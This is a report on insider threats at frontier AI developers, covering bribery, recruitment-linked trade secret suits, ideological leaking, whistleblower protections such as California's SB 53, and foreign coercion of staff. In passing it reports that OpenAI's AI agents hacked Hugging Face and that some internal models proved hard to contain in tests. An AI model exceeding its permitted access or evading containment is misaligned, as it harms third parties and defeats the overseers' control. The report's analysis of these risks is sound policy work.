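The best-documented case of a foreign state paying someone inside a Silicon Valley company is that of Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. A Saudi official gave him a luxury watch at a meeting in London in December 2014, according to the account of his trial in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*. Abouammo later valued the watch at $42,000 when he tried to sell it on Craigslist.

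After the meeting Abouammo began looking up private information about Twitter accounts, including one belonging to an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. In February 2015 the official sent $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. Abouammo moved the money to the United States in small transfers with false descriptions. Another $100,000 arrived shortly after he left Twitter, with a note apologising for the delay.

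In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, money laundering and other offences, and acquitted him on five fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and the two payments. *SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary for federal public defenders, puts the cash at $300,000. A co-defendant, also a former Twitter employee, fled the country and has not been tried.

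An appeals court later upheld Abouammo's conviction but told the trial judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case*. Raymond's (2026) *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his separate conviction for falsifying a document because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state. That ruling did not clear him of working for the Saudis.

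A prosecutor told the jury that the bribes came to three times Abouammo's salary, according to The Western Journal's *Ex-Twitter Manager Sentenced to Prison for Spying and Money Laundering*. If the prosecutor meant the $242,000 in bribes, the salary was about $80,000. At OpenAI, $242,000 is about two months of average stock pay for an employee.

### A better job: xAI's former engineer

A rival company can reward someone for what they know by giving them a better job, without offering a bribe. Changing jobs is legal and very common in AI, and nobody can leave behind everything they have learned. The move becomes an insider problem when the recruit also takes files, or passes on secrets while still working for the old employer.

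In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI. PPC Land reports that he joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 initial engineers and that, according to xAI, he had access to components across its entire technology. His pay included shares, and xAI says it let him sell about $7 million of them because it valued his work and wanted to keep him.

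Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claim that the researcher received money from the share sales on 23 and 25 July and, also on 25 July, copied trade secrets to his own devices. According to xAI, he resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. xAI says that it noticed the copying on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, and that he admitted the theft in meetings and in a handwritten note, with his criminal lawyer present.

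These are all still allegations from xAI's complaint, which didn't name OpenAI as a defendant or claim that he ever started work there.

If xAI's dates are right, the money it paid to retain him didn't keep him there, and selling his shares may have removed a reason to stay. But the timing doesn't prove that the payout caused any copying. Employees often wait for a share sale before changing jobs, and most of them take nothing they shouldn't. xAI also doesn't describe anyone paying him for files. A good job may have been enough reward, or he may not have planned to trade the files for anything.

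xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to steal. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without permission to amend the complaint. In her view, asking a new hire about past work is a routine part of recruitment and doesn't amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The decision did not determine whether the engineer had taken anything.

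### Interviews as a market for secrets: Apple and OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees and the hardware company io Products on 10 July 2026. Gurman (2026) reports in *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple* that more than 400 former Apple staff had joined OpenAI, attracted by the chance to build new devices and by better salaries and stock options. The case concerns consumer hardware, but AI researchers could face the same kind of recruitment.

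Apple alleges that OpenAI encouraged candidates to study confidential material before their interviews and to bring in prototypes. In one example from the complaint, described in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), a former Apple engineer already working at OpenAI allegedly told an Apple colleague which proprietary material to study because it would help her get an offer. Apple also claims that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, a former Apple executive, coached recruits to hide where they were going so they could stay at Apple as long as possible.

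If these claims are true, the job offer depends partly on what the candidate brings, and the recruit has an incentive to keep collecting material after deciding to leave. The reward is paid through an ordinary employment contract rather than as a separate bribe, so it is very hard to distinguish from an honest recruit's pay.

OpenAI denies wrongdoing. It says it has no need for Apple's trade secrets and accuses Apple of presenting ordinary job interviews as theft. It also alleges that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple says it found no evidence of this. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports both claims in its coverage of a hearing on 14 October. At the hearing, the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against the use of Apple's information, but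 called Apple's request for a wide forensic search a "huge ask".

Mendes (2026) reports in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit* that OpenAI voluntarily agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continued. On 16 October the judge approved an agreement that also lets Apple's expert inspect copies of devices and accounts holding Apple information. The order made the injunction request moot but did not decide whether anyone took trade secrets, according to the Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026).

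In August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. In late October, the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

Apple also claims that someone at OpenAI asked an Apple supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique and misled the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed. If that is true, the supplier wasn't disloyal, so paying its staff more would not have helped.

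### Founding a company

A researcher who starts a company can earn far more than a salary without an offer from a rival. Investors may pay for the founder's reputation and know-how long before there is a product. Gurman reports that io Products had little beyond concepts and early prototypes when OpenAI bought it for $6.5 billion in 2025. He also reports that its founders included former Apple executives, one of whom had begun working on it before leaving Apple.

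Stolen work could give a founder a tempting head start, though founding a company is legitimate and a purchase price isn't evidence of theft. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets had founded a start-up in China while still on Google's payroll.

A share sale that makes a bribe less attractive to an employee may also make it easier for them to leave and start a company, because they can afford to work without a salary for a year and pay the first few colleagues. A foreign government could take advantage of this by investing in the company, and the founder might see little difference between its money and any other investor's.

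### What insiders have sold for

The sums paid to known spies look tiny beside what AI employees earn. The comparison below uses OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025, about $4,100 a day, and does not adjust the old payments for inflation.

| Insider | Known payment | Equivalent in average OpenAI stock pay |
|---|---|---|
| William Kampiles | $3,000 | Less than a day |
| Aldrich Ames, first payment | $50,000 | 12 days |
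| Ahmad Abouammo | $242,000 | 59 days |
| Robert Hanssen | $1.4 million | 11 months |
| Aldrich Ames, total | $2.7 million | 1.8 years |

US prices have roughly tripled since 1985, so in today's money Ames's first payment would be closer to five weeks of stock pay. Even so, an average OpenAI employee could receive more in shares over a few years than Moscow paid Ames for some of the CIA's most valuable secrets.

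Some buyers may still be able to afford an AI researcher. Past payments reflect what those particular spies would accept, and Ames chose his own opening figure. A buyer has no reason to pay $10 million to someone who asks for $50,000, so the payments show only that buyers were willing to spend at least that much. The figures also cover only spies who got caught.

Large bribes are hard to explain to a bank. Abouammo had to bring $100,000 into the country in small amounts, and $10 million would be much harder to explain. Paying through a job or an investment avoids most of that difficulty because large sums are normal in the industry, and no bank would ask why an AI researcher had received $3 million in stock pay over two years.

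The small bribes could still work on people who aren't profiting from the AI boom. At $60 an hour, a full-time worker earns about $125,000 a year, so Abouammo's $242,000 would be nearly two years' pay. The cheapest improvement for a developer may be to check which contractors and junior staff can access the model weights and remove any access they don't need.

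## Can beliefs about AGI turn a loyal employee into an insider?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can. Many people at frontier AI developers took their jobs because they expect someone to build AGI soon and think that how they build it will decide humanity's future.

Ideology is an unusual motive in the AI industry because a researcher may act on exactly what the employer told them at the interview. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, acted on beliefs her employer opposed. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". An employee who takes that literally could decide that the company has abandoned its mission, and that loyalty to the mission now means acting against the company.

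The stakes are also much larger than in most political causes. Suppose an employee thinks a leak would cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected lives saved, and losing a career or even going to prison seems minor by comparison. But nobody can estimate a leak's effect that precisely, and if it raised the risk by one in a million instead, it would cause 8,000 expected deaths.

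### What a believer might feel entitled to do

Some employees may conclude that their company is reckless because it is about to train a model that its own safety staff don't know how to control, and the people who would suffer if it went wrong don't know about the danger. On this view, managers have competitors to beat and shares to protect, regulators mostly see what the company shows them, and an employee with the test results may be the only person able to warn anyone. Leaking them then looks like a duty. Someone who has given up on warnings might go further and sabotage the training.

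The case for sabotage is much weaker than the case for a warning. Tampering makes a model's behaviour less predictable, which is what the employee feared, and a delay at one company helps rivals who may be less careful. Leaks can also help those rivals if they include usable research details.

A different employee may trust the company's engineering but worry about its power. If AGI can do the work of millions of experts, whoever controls it could overpower competitors and perhaps governments, and the company's board is unelected. Keeping the best models inside the company as a safety measure would strengthen this worry. Publishing the weights would at least prevent any single group from having the technology to itself.

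But publishing the weights would spread power unevenly, mainly to governments and large companies that already have the data centres to run a frontier model. Criminals could also rent enough computing power to run it, and the employee could never take the weights back.

An employee who believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting military advantage, and that their own country is losing the race, could see passing it their employer's secrets as national defence. The argument works equally well for any country, which is a reason to distrust it, but the employee may sincerely believe it.

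An employee might also come to believe that an AI system can suffer or has its own interests, and that preserving it against the company's wishes is justified because deleting it would be irreversible.

Each of these arguments leaves an irreversible decision to one person's private judgement, which creates a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 200 employees can access a model's weights and each honestly considers whether publishing them would help the world. Even if 199 decide it would be a disaster, the one who disagrees can still publish them, and is likely to have overestimated the benefits the most.

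### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

At least two physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, gave away its secrets for reasons like these.

Klaus Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in 1932 and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. In 1941 he began working on British atomic bomb research and soon offered to help Soviet intelligence. He later said he had believed that the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to the death. In 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed it.

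Money had very little to do with Fuchs's spying. He refused $1,500 from his courier, and when he later accepted £100, he described it as a symbolic commitment to the cause. His colleagues knew him as a reserved man who babysat their children. He began to doubt Soviet policy after the war, and in January 1950 he confessed. A British court sentenced him to 14 years. He served nine and then moved to East Germany.

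Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos. In October 1944, on leave in New York, he and a friend went looking for a Soviet contact. Hall handed over information about implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. In a 1997 statement he said he had feared an American monopoly on atomic weapons, particularly if there was a depression after the war. He had expected only a brief contact, and he admitted he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state.

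The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but he didn't confess. Prosecutors never charged him, apparently because a trial would have revealed that the United States had decoded Soviet messages.

Both men were volunteers. Neither knew about the other, which meant that Soviet scientists could check one man's information against the other's.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. Some historians think it saved less, because a uranium shortage was also delaying the programme. Fuchs's confession led investigators to his courier, and from there to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953.

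It is still debatable whether Hall achieved what he wanted. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some people credit the balance between the two powers. But Hall helped arm Stalin, and historians disagree about whether having the bomb made him more willing to approve North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. At 19, Hall could not have predicted any of this.

Other scientists had similar worries but kept the secrets. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building a bomb, and spent much of his later life campaigning against nuclear weapons. In July 1945, 70 scientists in Chicago signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public surrender terms, but it never reached him.

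### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Soviet scientists who had the bomb design still needed uranium, reactors and factories, and took four years to test a weapon. Stolen model weights are a finished product, so a government with enough suitable computers might have the model running within days. But the bomb design stayed valuable for years, while a newer model can overtake a stolen one in months.

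Hall also had a clearer monopoly to worry about. Only one country was close to building the bomb in 1944, whereas several companies in more than one country are building frontier models today. An employee who publishes weights to prevent a monopoly is acting on a forecast that one will form. They may also be giving the model to every government and criminal group at once, while Hall gave his secrets to one state that was then an American ally.

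The biggest difference may be that a worried AI researcher has other options. Many have resigned, given interviews and signed public letters, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos worked under wartime military secrecy.

### How many staff are worried?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI employees made up 394 of the signatories, about one in ten of its workforce if it still had around the 4,000 employees it had in 2025.

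Some signatories added alarming comments. One member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a point at which AI improves itself faster and faster. A foreign national at Anthropic called a US-supported effort existential for the free world, which is another reason not to infer people's loyalties from their nationality.

But the letter is a poor measure of employees' willingness to rebel against their employers. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked for tools to slow the whole industry and didn't demand that their employers stop. They were also self-selected, so their number doesn't indicate what the average employee thinks.

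By November the reported worries had become more specific. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

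OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a serious argument inside the companies, but not what share of the staff is on each side.

The debate over keeping models internal could also move people from one belief to another. An employee who thinks the company is reckless might welcome the decision not to release a dangerous model, while a colleague who fears a monopoly would see the company keeping the world's most powerful technology for itself.

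### Why dissent is not betrayal

Hardly any of this involves anyone misusing their access. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 after three years and warned the public about AI in posts that 100 million people saw. He was due to testify before New York City Council the following month at its speaker's invitation, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Someone who resigns and criticises the company in public is much less of a security concern than someone who stays and says nothing, because resigning ends their access.

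Using dissent to find insiders would also work badly. A list of suspects based on *Pacing the Frontier* would name more than 1,000 people, including the head of Anthropic. It could easily miss someone like Fuchs, who had good reason to keep his politics to himself. Once staff learned that criticism led to an investigation, honest critics would stop speaking up too, and managers would lose their best chance of hearing about a problem early.

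### The three dismissals at OpenAI

A case at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell a safety dispute from a security breach. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed that it had parted ways with three members of its safety team. It said, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, that an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broke the company's trust. It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

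*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI didn't name the organisation.

Two of the three had worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its AI agents hacked Hugging Face. One of them was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. He said OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

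The dismissed researchers gave their account on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied being the source of a press article about how hard it was to monitor one of OpenAI's models. They also said they didn't believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates. They said OpenAI was writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and METR's contact had tried to follow the rules in place at the time.

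Their explanations for the other two cases are different. The second researcher had been working with people at several companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. The third had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

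One of the three researchers said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had violated clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). All three had recently spoken publicly about AI's risks, but Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting that linked those comments to the dismissals.

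OpenAI hasn't disclosed what information the researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It told Forlini that the violations were clear, but it didn't connect them to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the three ignored a rule, misread one that was changing, or did what their managers had asked. It also isn't clear that anyone was harmed.

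The company has publicly accused them of breaking its policies, but not of selling anything or spying for anyone, so it would be wrong to count them as ideological insiders. It would also be wrong to treat the case as proven retaliation, because a company can have good reasons for keeping the details of a security investigation private.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which should be uncontroversial. With written rules, employees would know what they have to follow and the company could show when someone had broken a rule.

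### When is a disclosure whistleblowing?

The same information can be a protected disclosure or a leak, depending on who receives it. A safety researcher at a California developer who has test results suggesting that a model could escape its controls and kill a large number of people can probably take them to the state's attorney general with legal protection. Giving them to a journalist without permission would be a leak, even if the public benefited. Whether the researcher can give them to an outside evaluator depends on what the company has authorised. Sending a rival the training code as well would be hard to defend as a warning.

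Until recently, employees had almost no protected way to raise this kind of concern. In 2024 an OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His case is good evidence that belief can outweigh a lot of money, and he acted on his belief without stealing anything.

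He was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help, since they generally protect reports of law-breaking and many of the risks the signatories feared weren't illegal. They wanted companies to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

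Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* reports the complaint and OpenAI's reply that it has since fixed the agreements.

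### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects frontier developers' employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but they don't have to prove it.

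The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Employees can also report breaches of the state's frontier AI transparency rules, however small the danger.

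Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, excluding any director or officer the report accuses.

An employee who sues must first show that their report probably contributed to the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. These requirements could matter a great deal when the company says it acted over a policy violation but the employee believes it was retaliating for a safety warning.

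Journalists and outside safety groups aren't on the list of people an employee may tell. Other employees still have California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers law-breaking. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis, so some of the people with the least to lose from a leak have the weakest lawful alternative. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) still counts the secure reporting channel and workplace notices as a step forward.

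### Proposals in Congress

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill would protect current and former employees who report law-breaking or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, so an engineer who warned the government that too many people could copy a model's weights would have some protection.

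Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face hack to show the difference the Senate bill could make. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who spotted the risk beforehand and warned a government body. The employee might have had to argue under SB 53 that the danger was catastrophic, whereas a "substantial and specific" danger would be enough under the Senate bill.

In June 2026 two of the bill's sponsors proposed nearly identical protections, this time covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower provisions. These were all still proposals in August 2026.

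Federal law could also weaken California's SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so employees could lose some of its protections unless Congress preserved or replaced them.

### Would better channels mean fewer leaks?

The usual argument is that people leak when they can't get anyone to listen. If they have a safe way to report a danger, some will use it instead of calling a journalist. Whoever receives the report can also correct the employee's mistakes. For example, an employee who has seen one frightening test result may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

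Official channels for raising concerns could plausibly keep employees from becoming insiders if they think their company is reckless but still trust a regulator or director to act. The channels are much less likely to work for employees with other beliefs. No official channel could have satisfied Fuchs, who wanted the Soviet Union to have the information. Hall wanted to end an American monopoly, so reporting his concerns to the American government would have been pointless. An employee who wants to publish model weights today is in a similar position, since no regulator is likely to do it for them.

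A bad reporting channel could make matters worse. If someone reports a danger and hears nothing for six months, the silence may convince them that the company really is reckless. The monthly updates in SB 53 are a sensible attempt to prevent that.

Past leaks don't show whether better internal channels for raising concerns would have prevented them. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked thousands of National Security Agency documents in 2013, said that he had raised his concerns internally and that the law gave contractors too little protection. The agency said it had found only one relevant email, in which he asked a legal question. Even if his account is right, he might still have leaked the documents if he'd had a better channel.

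The early evidence from AI companies is no clearer. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and confidential information still appeared in the press that autumn. But the law doesn't cover most staff, and there would be no record of any leaks it prevented.

Some direct evidence should come from California's attorney general, who must publish an annual summary of the reports received from employees under SB 53, starting in January 2027. Few reports could mean that staff have little to report, or that they don't trust the channel. Developers could find out which with an anonymous survey asking staff whether they know how to report a danger and whether they would expect to keep their jobs afterwards.

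## How can a foreign state put pressure on AI staff?

A state that can't buy or persuade an AI researcher can try coercion, threatening to harm the researcher or someone they love if they refuse. Refusing a bribe or an appeal to patriotism, by contrast, leaves the researcher no worse off than before.

In practice the methods overlap. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) describes a German case in which prosecutors accuse a married couple of cultivating professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. The couple allegedly drew some of them to China to give paid lectures that were described as civilian but delivered to state arms companies. If that is right, the couple paid and deceived the professors but didn't coerce them. It would become coercion if somebody later threatened to tell a professor's university who had attended.

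### The holds a state can use

Threatening relatives in the home country is probably the strongest form of pressure. In 2017 a group working for Beijing flew an 82-year-old man from China to New Jersey to warn his son, a former Chinese official, that the family would suffer unless the son came home. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men in 2023 for their parts in the campaign. The group wanted the son's return rather than secrets, but the same threat could work on a researcher with access to model weights.

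Pressure through relatives doesn't always work. In early 2018 Chinese authorities detained more than 20 relatives of Gulchehra Hoja, a journalist in Washington for the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, but she kept reporting.

The pressure can also be much vaguer. A local official might visit a researcher's parents and ask politely about their daughter's job in California. The parents then mention the visit to her on the phone. Because nobody has made a threat, she would struggle to explain to her employer what she was reporting.

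A state can also put pressure on AI staff by restricting their travel, especially if they need to go home. Under Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026, citizens who break technology export regulations can be banned from leaving the country. Those who commit illegal acts abroad can face a ban of six months to three years from the day they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A Singapore political scientist told the news agency AFP that the authorities could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) notes that an embassy can supply the evidence and the government of the person's home province can make the decision. A researcher in San Francisco with a sick father in Hunan may have no way of knowing what the embassy or the provincial government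 has concluded.

China has gone further with AI specialists at its own companies. By May 2026, leading staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports. In September, China extended the restrictions to some spouses and children, who now need approval even for short trips. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that this is not a blanket ban and that it is unclear whether every restricted person's family faces the same rules.

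These limits seem intended to keep Chinese know-how in China, so they aren't evidence of pressure on staff at American developers. But some of those staff presumably have a sibling or an old classmate who works at a Chinese AI company and now depends on officials' goodwill to travel.

A state can also claim that its citizens have a legal duty to help. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts" in accordance with the law. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases.

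Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires citizens to assist state intelligence work, but people sometimes overstate its effect by citing it as if it made every Chinese citizen a potential agent. It can't make anyone willing to help, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches citizens living abroad. The law probably matters most to people who are in China or about to visit, because it leaves them no obvious legal ground for refusing. A government that can detain someone's relatives has little need of a statute to put pressure on that person. Other governments, including the American one, can also secretly compel companies to hand over data, though a US company can challenge the order in court.

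Debt often starts as a money motive but can become a means of coercion. Martin and Heijmans report Taiwan's claim that Chinese operatives search social media for indebted soldiers, offer them loans, and then press them for secrets and introductions to colleagues. The soldier takes the loan because he wants the money, but he keeps cooperating because he fears the lender. Debt is the easiest of these pressures for an employer to remove, because a developer can lend an employee $50,000 far more easily than it can get his mother out of a country.

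Blackmail with compromising material is the classic method. John Vassall was a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow in the 1950s, when Britain treated sex between men as a crime. The KGB photographed him at a party it had arranged and threatened to expose him. Vassall spied for about seven years, and took the KGB's money as well. The threat worked largely because he could have been prosecuted in Britain and would almost certainly have lost his job.

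The compromising material can also be the target's first small favour. In the earlier example, a researcher gives a friendly consultant an organisation chart. If the developer dismisses people for that, the consultant can threaten to expose the researcher, and a stricter rule makes the threat more effective.

### Why pay and conviction offer little protection

An employee under this kind of pressure may love the job, believe in the company's mission and detest the government making the threats, so colleagues who vouch for their loyalty may be right. Political exiles could be especially exposed, since a government is more likely to target the families of its critics than those of its supporters.

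Money protects staff from some kinds of pressure. A rich employee can clear a debt, hire a good immigration lawyer, and perhaps move their parents abroad before they come to harm. But $10 million won't get a father out of detention, and high pay makes some threats worse. Someone who would lose $4 million in unvested shares if they were sacked has more reason to fear exposure than someone who could quickly find a similar job.

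A state may also have to offer several million dollars to bribe a researcher who already has $40 million, whereas a threat that works costs it almost nothing.

Burkett points out that coerced agents do as little as they can get away with, which offers some comfort. A researcher coerced into explaining months of training results could leave out the important parts without anyone noticing. This reluctance protects model weights much less, because a stolen copy works just as well if the thief was coerced.

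Coercion was rare among the recent offenders Herbig studied, but I wouldn't assume the same rate at AI developers. Many of those offenders had been through government vetting, which asks about foreign relatives and so may screen out people who could be threatened through them. Someone who spies out of fear also doesn't show the sudden spending that can expose a paid spy.

### What the AI companies have reported

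*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Financial Times report on the biggest technology companies' efforts to catch up with spying by hostile states. The head of Strider, a company that sells intelligence about such threats, said that states now target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries. Strider has a commercial interest in saying so, but the companies' spending suggests they agree. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

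Walls and turnstiles keep out people without a pass. They do nothing about a frightened employee who has one.

Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic warned in a filing with US regulators that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on its staff. It also wrote that it had been, and expected to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities".

Anthropic says that false applicants have already targeted it. North Korea runs the best-known scheme of this kind, placing IT workers in remote jobs at Western companies and taking most of their wages, and some of those workers may themselves be acting under duress. Anthropic's warning about pressure on staff, however, describes only something that could happen. Companies include many such warnings in listing documents, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't told, so this one is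 weak evidence that anyone has threatened an Anthropic employee.

There appears to be no public case in which a court has found that a foreign state coerced an employee of a frontier AI developer. Such coercion may be very rare. It may also go unreported because the employee fears for their family or job, the company fears for its reputation, and the state wants to be able to use the same methods again. Two episodes in November 2026 come closest, but neither involves a frontier developer or a proven threat used to obtain secrets.

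### The Palantir stalking charge

US prosecutors have charged a Russian man with conspiring to act as an agent of Moscow, acting as an unregistered foreign agent, interstate stalking and identity document fraud. He allegedly targeted employees of a company that the indictment doesn't name but press reports identify as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. The accused, who is presumed innocent, has been in custody since his first court appearance on 2 November (Maxwell, 2026, *Russian National Indicted in Alleged Spy Operation Targeting Palo Alto Tech Workers*).

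In *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, Martin (2026) reports that prosecutors allege handlers recruited a Russian man through the messaging app Telegram, and that he entered the United States illegally from Mexico. The handlers allegedly sent him "target packages" on particular Palantir employees, including one executive, with their home addresses, relatives, career histories, and "strengths and weaknesses".

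He allegedly dressed as a food delivery driver and knocked on doors to check who lived there. He also photographed laptop screens at cafés near the Palo Alto office, and carried equipment that his handlers could operate remotely to collect data from nearby employees. It is unclear from the court filings whether the handlers obtained any data.

The investigation began after he followed a woman from the office for nearly 30 miles. He allegedly made illegal turns and ran a red light as she tried to lose him. She called the emergency number, and a police patrol car came to her aid. When police contacted him, he said he had wanted to ask her on a date. Investigators say he received three cash payments of $15,000, and that his handlers told him he was working for "the Motherland".

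*U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as 'Foreign Agent'* (The Moscow Times, 2026) quotes a US official who called the alleged stalking a "state-sponsored operation to target and harass" staff because their company helped Ukraine. Nobody has alleged that the man or his handlers demanded secrets from anyone. But a file that combines an employee's weaknesses with the names and addresses of their family is what an intelligence service would want before making a threat, and it would be just as useful for planning a friendly approach or a physical attack.

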